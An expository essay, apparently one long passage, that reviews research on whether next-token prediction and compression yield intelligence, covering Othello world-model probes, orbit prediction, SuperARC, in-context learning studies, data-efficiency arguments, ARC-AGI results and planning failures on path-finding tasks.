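All these measurements concern lossless compression, in which the original text must be recoverable. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead describes training as lossy compression. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file, for example, discards detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. A network that predicts text can likewise discard whatever in its input doesn't help predict what comes next.

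They measured this by estimating how much a network's internal state reveals about the text it has read and about the text that follows. Dividing the second amount by the first gives a score that approaches 1 when the network keeps only information useful for prediction. In a model with 7 billion weights, both amounts increased early in training. Later, as the log loss levelled off, the model slowly lost information about its input and the score approached 1. A model with 1 billion weights went through the first phase but not the second.

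Across 47 models, this score had a correlation of 0.52 with average results on six benchmarks. Information about the following text, by itself, had almost no correlation with those results (0.08). The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was how clearly a model's internal state distinguished answers people had preferred from answers they had rejected. In two families of models, post-training increased this information about preferences but barely changed how much the model retained about its input.

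The two studies measured different things, so the 0.52 is not a failed replication of Huang's 0.95. Conklin's estimate is also rough, because it relates a network's state to single tokens rather than whole passages. Still, Conklin's results suggest why two equally good compressors can differ in ability. Training on prediction pushes a network to discard information that is irrelevant to the next token, and some information that matters for a useful answer may help very little with that prediction.

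### The board inside an Othello model

Benchmark scores don't show whether a predictor has found the rule behind its data. Researchers can check this more directly when they know the rule, as they do with board games.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, each written only as a list of the squares played. The lists did not include the disc colours or show the board, and the model was not given the rules.

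After training, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li's group chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which make up a quarter of all possible games. That copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Its error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% when it read from an untrained model. Because a probe can find information that a model never uses, they also altered the internal activity until the probe read one disc as black instead of white. The model's predicted moves changed to those legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using its internal representation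 of the board to choose its moves.

A simpler probe, which could only take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, had failed with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc changes every turn. When the researchers labeled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the simpler probe worked, and they could change the model's moves by adding a suitable list of numbers to its internal state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board information in seven language models trained on the game, with accuracy of up to 99%.

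These experiments are strong evidence that next-token training can produce more than a list of which words tend to follow which. The training data never included the board, yet the model had to reconstruct it to predict well.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained Othello model also uses the board when it learns something new. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained the model further on 100 labelled examples, and tested it on other games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a model that learned the labels from the board position would give all such games the same label.

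The transformer did no better at this than an untrained network, scoring 0.70 against 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four other kinds of network improved with next-move training. But all five became worse at telling different positions apart, and they were most likely to confuse positions that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa's group trained a model to draw the board, it often drew one with misplaced discs but the correct legal moves. The group concludes that these models recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move.

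The two sets of findings are compatible. Li's interventions show that the model contains board information that affects its moves, while Vafa's test shows that this information need not guide what the model learns next. One would expect the second result from the training task. Log loss rewards a network for distinguishing two positions only if the difference affects some later move, and the most immediate effect is on which moves are legal.

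### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling objects and tides. Vafa and colleagues used this history to test whether a model that predicts well also learns the more general law behind its predictions.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² (a measure of fit whose maximum is 1) above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

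The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law they followed, the group used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none were sensible. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

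However, predicting the orbits in the training data did not require Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. A network that works out the ellipse from earlier positions can predict later ones without representing any force.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that this happens once two technical problems are fixed. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so their model began training with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space. Liu's group used ordinary coordinates instead, and added random noise to the earlier positions during training to keep small errors from building up. They also simplified the problem to a single planet and a sun of fixed mass.

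They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but it read the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two, the probe read the force more accurately than the shape, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. Two positions give little more than the planet's location and velocity, so the network has to calculate how gravity will bend the path.

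The network that fitted ellipses was also the better predictor, because it could average out noise over 100 positions instead of two. Choosing the network with the lowest error would therefore have favored Kepler's description of orbits over Newton's. Liu's group compares fitting an ellipse to memorizing the data. That comparison seems unfair, because an ellipse is a real and very compact rule, though it applies only to orbits.

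This limits the argument that compression leads to understanding. Compression favors the shortest description of the data at hand, and a deeper law shortens that description only if the data include enough different things that it explains. Newton's law would save many bits in a collection that also contained tides, falling apples and moons. A language model's training text has that variety, so the orbit experiments are weak evidence about what such a model could find. The text also states Newton's law, which makes it hard to tell whether a model that uses the law inferred it from other data or learned it from those statements.

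### SuperARC, a test of finding short programs

Hector Zenil argues that language models compress only statistically, and he has tested that view. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), his team built a benchmark called SuperARC, based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to find a short program that reproduces some data and predicts what follows. The test doesn't rely on human knowledge or on questions whose answers models could have memorized.

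For example, one program for the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 prints those five numbers. It is correct, but it compresses nothing and does not predict the next number. Another program prints the square of each whole number in turn, so it predicts 36 next. The team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta's models, among others. The models generally did no better than programs that just print the given sequence. Some newer versions did worse than their predecessors, and the team found no sign of a breakthrough towards general intelligence.

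The results are a problem for the view that compression is intelligence, because language models compress text very well but did badly on a test based on the same principle. One explanation is that a low log loss requires good probabilities, while SuperARC requires a model to write out an explicit rule, and a network can use a rule it cannot state. The Othello model, for instance, could not have written down the rules of Othello. Post-training may also explain why some newer chatbots did worse, since it changes what a model does with its predictions.

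The test also has a weakness with short sequences. When a sequence has only a few symbols, the shortest program may be one that prints it, so printing is clearly a failure only when the sequence is long enough for a rule to save space. The 2025 results are at least 20 months old as of December 2026, and much has changed since.

Zenil's view has shifted somewhat. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview that followed the study's publication in *Nature Communications*, he still says that the models did poorly as the problems became more complex, and that they patch together things they have seen before. But he also says that pattern matching with more data has gone further than he expected, and that language models compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning.

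By then, ChatGPT had supplied the main logical step in solving a 60-year-old problem posed by Erdős. Zenil attributes such successes to systems that combine a language model with symbolic tools, which carry out explicit steps of logic or calculation. If he is right, these successes are evidence about the combined systems rather than about next-token prediction alone. The successes still count against the claim that systems built on language models can do nothing new once they run out of familiar examples.

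## Whether models learn new tasks from context, and at what cost

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, left open whether the model learns new tasks from its prompt or only recognizes tasks from its training. Researchers can't settle this for GPT-3 because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. They have instead studied small networks, choosing every training task themselves so that they know which test tasks are new.

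### Fitting functions from examples in a prompt

In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford trained a transformer on linear functions. Each function multiplied each of 20 input numbers by its own hidden coefficient and added the results. Each prompt listed random inputs with their outputs, all from one function, and the transformer had to predict the output for the next input.

With its weights fixed, the trained network did almost as well on new functions as least squares, the standard statistical method for this problem. Least squares needs 20 examples to determine 20 coefficients exactly. The network's error was about 0.02 after 20 examples and below 0.001 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The network could not have done this by recalling functions from training, because even the closest of the 32 million functions it was trained on would typically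 give an error of about 0.2 on a new function.

How can a network with fixed weights fit a function? In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Take a temporary linear model whose coefficients w all start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes them to

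w = η × the sum, over all examples i, of yᵢ × xᵢ,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of example i, and η is the step size. The temporary model's prediction for a new input q is then

η × the sum, over all examples i, of yᵢ × (xᵢ · q),

where xᵢ · q means multiplying the two inputs entry by entry and adding up the results. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can compute exactly this. It compares q with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble q.

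For example, suppose the input (1, 0) has output 2 and (0, 1) has output 3. With a step size of 1, the prediction for (1, 1) is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, which is correct. When von Oswald's group trained such layers from scratch, their predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient descent step. Deeper networks behaved like several steps of an improved version of gradient descent.

This is learning in a fairly literal sense, though only of very simple functions. The evidence that large language models do the same is weaker. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with real gradient descent in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, and found that the order of the examples affected the two differently.

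Such a learner can fail when inputs are not the usual size. Doubling every input in the example, while keeping the same function, gives outputs of 4 for (2, 0) and 6 for (0, 2). For a new input of (2, 2), the right answer is 10, but the formula gives 4 × 4 + 6 × 4 = 40. The error arises because training fixed a step size that suits inputs of the usual size, and nothing in the prompt can change it.

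Full transformers handle some changes of this kind but not others. Garg's network became less accurate when the experimenters stretched the inputs more in some directions than in others. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers on several families of functions, including linear functions and sine waves. The networks quickly identified which family a prompt came from but did badly on functions that blended two families.

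### Selecting a task or learning one

Yadlowsky's networks seem to have been selecting among patterns they had already learned, which can look just like new learning. Suppose two networks have trained on text from the same two sources. The letter A is nearly always followed by B in one source and by C in the other. One network has stored both patterns, while the other counts what has followed A so far in the prompt. Both will adapt within a few letters to a prompt from either source. But if D has followed A twenty times in the prompt, the first network will still predict B or C, as if the prompt were an odd sample from one of its two sources, while the second will predict D.

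Testing a model on a task whose right answers differ from those of every training task can show whether it learns new tasks from context or only selects among tasks it learned in training. This test requires knowing the training set, so the cleanest results come from small networks.

In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues ran this test with varying numbers of training tasks. The tasks were again linear functions, with 8 input numbers, some random noise and 16 examples per prompt. They compared each trained network with two statistical rules. One uses only the training functions, weighted by how well they fit the prompt, and the other allows any linear function. With few training functions, the networks predicted much like the first rule and did badly on new functions. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 training functions, they began to behave like the second rule and could fit functions outside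 the training set.

This result is surprising given the theorem that the best predictor is a Bayesian mixture of the training tasks. When the training set is a finite list of functions, that mixture only selects among the functions on the list, however long the list is. A network that fits any function has a slightly higher training loss than this ideal predictor. So in this experiment, the ability to learn new tasks came from falling short of the ideal, presumably because one general procedure was easier to find and store than tens of thousands of separate functions.

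Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the inner workings of networks that do each of these things. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states and its own probabilities for moving between them. They varied the number of chains in the set and tested the networks on chains outside it.

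With few chains, the network learned to identify the chain and retrieve its stored table, and it failed on unfamiliar chains. With many, it abruptly learned to count which state had followed which in the prompt, and it then predicted unfamiliar chains as well as possible. The two methods used different circuits:

- In the selecting circuit, the network builds a summary of the whole sequence, which identifies the chain and determines which stored probabilities it uses.
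- In the learning circuit, the first layer records which state came before each state. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the present state and reads off what followed them.

Selecting one chain from a list works with shorter prompts than estimating a whole table, because it takes less evidence. However, the network must store every chain.

When Gibson and colleagues trained a network on an intermediate number of chains, it first learned the general method and later lost it. With further training it stored the chains, and its predictions for unfamiliar chains got worse even as its training loss fell again. This is a problem for treating training loss as a measure of intelligence, because the loss can fall while the network becomes less general. Their results suggest that above a second threshold in the number of chains, the network can no longer store them reliably and stays general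 however long it trains. Because web text is so varied, large models are probably above such a threshold for most kinds of task, but nobody has measured this.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. The general network can handle any table of probabilities, but not a sequence in which each state depends on the previous two. Fitting an unfamiliar linear function can likewise count as selecting one from an infinite family. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues therefore reserve "substantially novel" for a task that requires behaviour unlike that of every predictor in the training mixture.

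Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on coins of every bias and prompted them with arbitrary numbers instead of coin flips. Six such inputs were enough for near-perfect predictions of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Neither these prompts nor ordinary flips worked for an even mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, but adjusting the weights did. The researchers concede that it is hard to say what is substantially novel for a large language model, whose training mixture nobody knows.

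### What large models take from a prompt

Giving a model examples that contradict what it already knows can test whether it learns a task from the prompt or only recognizes it. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google wrote prompts with reversed labels, so that favourable film reviews were labelled negative and hostile ones positive. A model that only recognizes the task will label new reviews in the usual way, while one that learns the labels from the prompt will reverse them. Small models largely ignored the reversal, and the largest ones followed it. Sufficiently large models can therefore learn a rule from examples, though this rule was a small change to a familiar task.

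Google's 2024 report on its Gemini 1.5 models describes a harder test: translating Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Given a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in its prompt, the model translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The model could already translate other languages, but it had to get Kalamang's words and grammar from the prompt.

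Many apparent successes are less clear. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialized systems for data such as tables and graphs (networks of points and links). The models are competitive when there are very few examples to learn from, but Rezaee cites work by Bordt and colleagues in which some strong results of this kind could not be distinguished from memorization of the test data. Rezaee also cites a study in which Fatemi and colleagues described the same graph to the same model in different words, which changed accuracy by between 4.8 and 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A model that had inferred the structure of the graph should not be so sensitive to the wording.

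Training also influences how much a model relies on its prompt. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of long books, varying only the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. Scores on tests of language understanding and knowledge rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. They suggest that when a model can retrieve a fact from a few pages back, training does less to store that fact in its weights.

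In a second experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on exam questions with eight documents each, of which none, four or all eight were from the right field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better than the others when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when there were no documents and worse still when the documents were misleading. The researchers call this "context addiction". The models were small by current standards, and the first set of tests used short questions, which favour short context windows. Still, the results suggest that knowing things and learning from the prompt partly compete, because both lower the same loss.

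### How much text a child needs

Even if large models can learn from context, they are trained on far more text than a person takes in. In a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times Patel's figure for a person, and the biggest training runs use around a million times that figure. Patel's figure is a rough guess, but even a tenfold error would leave a large gap. It is also of the same order as the 100 million words that BabyLM, a contest for training models on child-sized data, allows for roughly the first 13 years of life.

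One reply is that evolution did most of the training before birth. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the weights of leading models take up terabytes. The genome is too small to contain a trained brain's connections, but it could contain a good learning procedure, which Patel thinks evolution found. This answer is convincing about stored knowledge, but it implies that people start with something the models lack.

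Another reply is that children also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates this sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would close much of the gap. But people born blind or deaf miss a large share of it and are no less intelligent as a result. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on gwern.net, makes the same point and also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore. In theory, choosing one's own data can be vastly more efficient than learning from whatever data arrives. According to the essay, this probably doesn't explain the gap, since what children choose to do doesn't look especially informative.

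Could larger models close the gap, given that they learn more from each token? The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, perhaps 20 times the number of weights in a leading model. Patel uses a formula from the 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model to argue that size cannot make up the difference. The formula estimates the loss of a model with N weights after training on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

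E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. The second term is the penalty for limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. At the combination that uses the least compute for a given loss, a 1% change in size must affect the loss as much as a 1% change in data, which makes the size penalty 0.28/0.34, or about 82%, of the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty could be 1.82 times as large for the same total loss. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is negligible beside a factor of 75,000.

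The calculation is right, but it is about the data needed to reach a given loss, and people never reach that loss. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do. People become competent without learning to predict the wording of millions of strangers, so some of what a model learns from its trillions of tokens is a skill that no child acquires. How much is unknown. To show that the comparison is misleading, someone would have to train a network to the level of an educated adult on 200 million tokens, which nobody has yet done.

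### Whether slow learning counts against intelligence

Patel's better argument is that even after their initial training, models need a lot of help to learn each new skill. Someone who has been to school doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. By Patel's account, AI companies still hire hundreds of experts for each new skill, even for turning old documents into polished Word files, and models make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task during reward-based training. If the first trillions of tokens only made up for what humans get from evolution and childhood, later skills should take much less training than this.

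Driving is the standard example of people learning from less data than machines. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, counters that a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice are fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining. This answers the naive comparison between 20 hours and millions of miles, but not Patel's version, which includes the earlier years. It also doesn't explain why teaching new skills to already trained language models takes so many resources.

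Eddy Keming Chen's group, which gave the example of the slow chess master, would not count this inefficiency against a model. Johnson reports that the group doesn't regard efficiency as a defining quality of intelligence. This seems right for a skill that a system already has. In Patel's economic version of the argument, a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations, so it can afford to be extremely wasteful.

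But a claim of *general* intelligence also covers skills that a system does not have yet. If the slow chess master needed another ten years to learn draughts and ten more for backgammon, people would admire the play but doubt that the master's intelligence was general. So the amount of data a model needs to learn its next skill matters more than the amount it needed for the skills it already has. This amount differs greatly between tasks. Models pick up the rules of an invented game from a page of text, but may need thousands of expert examples to do a routine office job reliably.

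### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet designed around his definition of intelligence, are the best-known tests of how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle consists of a few pairs of small grids with coloured cells, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is correct. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes one puzzle in which a green line has to reach a red line, turning whenever it hits a wall, and another in which a large object shrinks and takes on the colour of the dots scattered around it.

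Version 1 was the first on which a model scored well, when OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024. But a program that searched combinations of hand-written rules, without learning anything, had already reached 40%, so some of the puzzles were a weaker test of learning than Chollet intended.

Version 2 has the same format but harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 contest, a team called NVARC, scored 24.03%. The team trained its model on many synthetic puzzles and also used test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. The system learns from those examples, but because its weights change, this goes beyond learning from context. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on version 2 and 97.5% on version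 1.

Those results come from large commercial models. Contest entries have to be far cheaper. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. In the contest whose results came out on December 4, 2026, the winner scored 91.25% on version 2 and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The best contest score had nearly quadrupled in a year.

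Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar, turn-based environments that an agent has to explore. The agent gets no instructions, so it must find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. People with no preparation solved all 135 environments. The best score of any leading model at launch was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

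The scores are this low partly because of the scoring rule. For each level of a game, ARC Prize takes the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. Scores for each level are capped at 100%. The rule counts only moves in the game, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score. Version 3 therefore measures how efficiently a system learns from interaction, and its scores are not comparable with those of earlier versions.

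Scores rose quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record at 7.8% until Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's unpublished set of games, at a cost of about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that in December a team called Tufa Labs won the contest for version 3 with 72.56%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special adapter from its developer. A perfect score means using no more actions than the human player on any level.

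### What the scores depend on

The software around a model greatly affects its score. ARC Prize's original setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second test in which the model kept its reasoning between moves and the software summarized older material. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the original setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%.

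The meta-learning account predicts this. An agent with fixed weights holds everything it has learned about a game in its context, so wiping the context after each move undoes most of the learning. Chollet accepted settings of this kind because they are available to all users and OpenAI had not developed them for the test. He ruled out software built for the benchmark, with good reason. With hand-made software, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the software contained their understanding of the game and the model had learned little.

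Preparation during training is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of version 3 became public, and The Decoder considers it plausible but unproven that the company trained the model on similar games. Opus 5 showed a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8, on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

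An ARC-AGI score doesn't divide by prior knowledge and experience, as Chollet's definition of intelligence does. The benchmark only tries to make prior knowledge useless by using unfamiliar tasks, which gets harder each year that a format is public. The 2026 results are good evidence that systems built on language models can learn unfamiliar games from a small number of moves. They provide little evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the scores don't account for the trillions of tokens used in training. They also don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because all the leading systems have gone through reward-based training as well.

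### Solving puzzles by compression alone

At the opposite extreme, Liao and Gu's CompressARC has no pretraining and only 76,000 weights. It starts afresh on each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. The idea is to look for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with the missing grid filled in any way. By Occam's razor, that program should fill in the grid according to the puzzle's rule.

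Searching through all programs would take far too long, so the system searches through the settings of a small network:

1. The network receives an input made of random numbers and outputs a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing one.
2. The system adds up two code lengths: the bits needed to specify the input, and the bits needed to correct the network's predictions for the known cells. The missing grid adds nothing to the total.
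3. Gradient descent adjusts the input and the weights to reduce this total. It takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes per puzzle.
4. The network's output for the missing grid is the answer.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre: red above, blue below, green to the right and yellow to the left. After 50 steps, the network reproduced the blue lines. After 350, it coloured most boxes correctly, with some untidy edges. By the end, 14 of the 18 parts of its input contained no information. The other four recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

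CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in version 1, while a standard image network trained only on each puzzle's examples solved 0.75%. This is some of the most direct evidence available for the compression view, because finding a short description was enough to solve some new problems without text, next-token prediction or a store of earlier examples. The result also bears on Patel's argument by showing that some such puzzles can be solved without enormous amounts of data.

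The total that the system minimizes leaves out the network's weights, which differ for every puzzle and would have to be part of any program that prints the puzzle. At 16 bits each, the weights take up about 1.2 million bits, while listing the colours in ten grids of 30 by 30 cells takes about 30,000. The complete program is therefore much longer than a plain list of the puzzle's colours, and "shortest description" is true only of the part that the system counts.

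The other reason is the network's design, which Liao and Gu built by hand for these puzzles and improved by studying the public training set. The network treats all colours alike, gives equivalent answers when a grid is rotated or flipped, and has built-in operations such as shifting a picture by one cell. By Chollet's measure, CompressARC uses almost no experience but a lot of prior knowledge. The design acts like a programming language in which the rules of ARC puzzles are short, and when the data is as small as one puzzle, the choice of language can determine the answer.

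## Whether training on text can lead to planning and discovery

A long proof or a research project takes thousands of steps that build on each other, many more than an ARC-AGI puzzle, and its result may be something nobody has written down before. Critics argue that a model trained to predict text will fail to keep so many steps coherent, or will at best repeat what people already know.

### Errors that compound

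Yann LeCun's best-known argument against next-token predictors is about how they write, with each token becoming part of the model's own input. Let e be the probability that a token makes the answer wrong. If e is the same at every token and nothing can undo an error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, 100 tokens are all correct 37% of the time, and 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 attempts. Training can lower the error rate, but the chance of success still falls toward zero as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this chance halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and about every 700 at 0.1%. LeCun was still calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive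 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions. One is that errors are independent. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong overall, but all the errors fall in a tenth of its answers, on subjects it knows little about. The other nine-tenths are then perfect, however long they are. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

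The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.01 at each token and, once off course, returns with probability 0.2 at each token. In the long run it leaves the course as often as it returns, so the probability p of being on course satisfies 0.01p = 0.2(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.95. After 1,000 tokens, this model has about a 95% chance of being on course, while LeCun's formula gives 0.004%.

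If errors are independent and permanent, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%. In March they had completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with a predicted 5%. This is a rough test, because length is measured in hours of human work rather than tokens and the longer tasks may differ in kind, but success fell with length much more slowly than predicted.

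### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that compounding errors would only show that a model fails to carry out a plan. The model might still predict each step of a good plan accurately, in which case a separate program could catch its mistakes and backtrack. They object instead that next-token training may never teach the model to plan.

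They tested this with a simple path-finding puzzle on graphs. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. For example, take the list

C–F, S–B, M–T, S–C, F–K, B–M

with start S and goal T. Two paths leave S, and the correct one is S, B, M, T. Only the choice of B takes any planning, because every later point has just one way forward. Even that choice is easy for someone who starts at the goal and works back from T to M, from M to B, and from B to S.

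In next-token training, a model predicts each token from the *true* tokens before it, even if it would have got those wrong. To predict M, it is given B and only has to find the link that begins with B. This shortcut works for every point after the first choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to plan only from the choice of B. But a method that gets any link of the backward chain wrong does no better at that choice than guessing, so small changes to the weights produce no sign of progress.

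The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The models learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the right path no more often than chance, about one time in five when there were five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

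This failure increases log loss, so it isn't evidence against using log loss to measure success. The goal determines the right first step, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss on that step, while a model that guesses among five paths has a loss of 2.3 bits. Training doesn't teach the model to plan, even though planning would lower the loss. The puzzle is therefore evidence against the claim that training on prediction reliably produces intelligence, but it is compatible with the claim that perfect prediction requires intelligence.

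### Changing the objective or showing the working

Small changes to the training task let Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learn the puzzle. They learned it when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. On some of the easier graphs, they also learned it when dummy tokens hid the true answer during training, so that they had to work out the whole path from the list of links.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, although the models still wrote one token at a time afterwards. On graphs with two paths, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. In a simplified version of this task, the trained network found the goal first and then traced the path back from it. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about setting variables to true or false to satisfy a list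 of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when models predicted seven tokens at once. On Countdown, a number game, it rose only from 60% to 65%.

Predicting extra tokens is not always enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that, on graphs with five longer paths, models trained to predict four tokens at once also failed. A model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test graph. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy for diffusion language models, which can fill in a text's tokens in any order.

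Next-token training can also succeed if the puzzle is presented differently. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) put the question before the graph and listed each path's links in order, and ordinary training worked in every trial. When the links were shuffled, it failed again. Frydenlund also trained models to output only the first step, where the shortcut doesn't help, and they failed too. This suggests the main problem is a lack of guidance about the steps between the goal and the answer.

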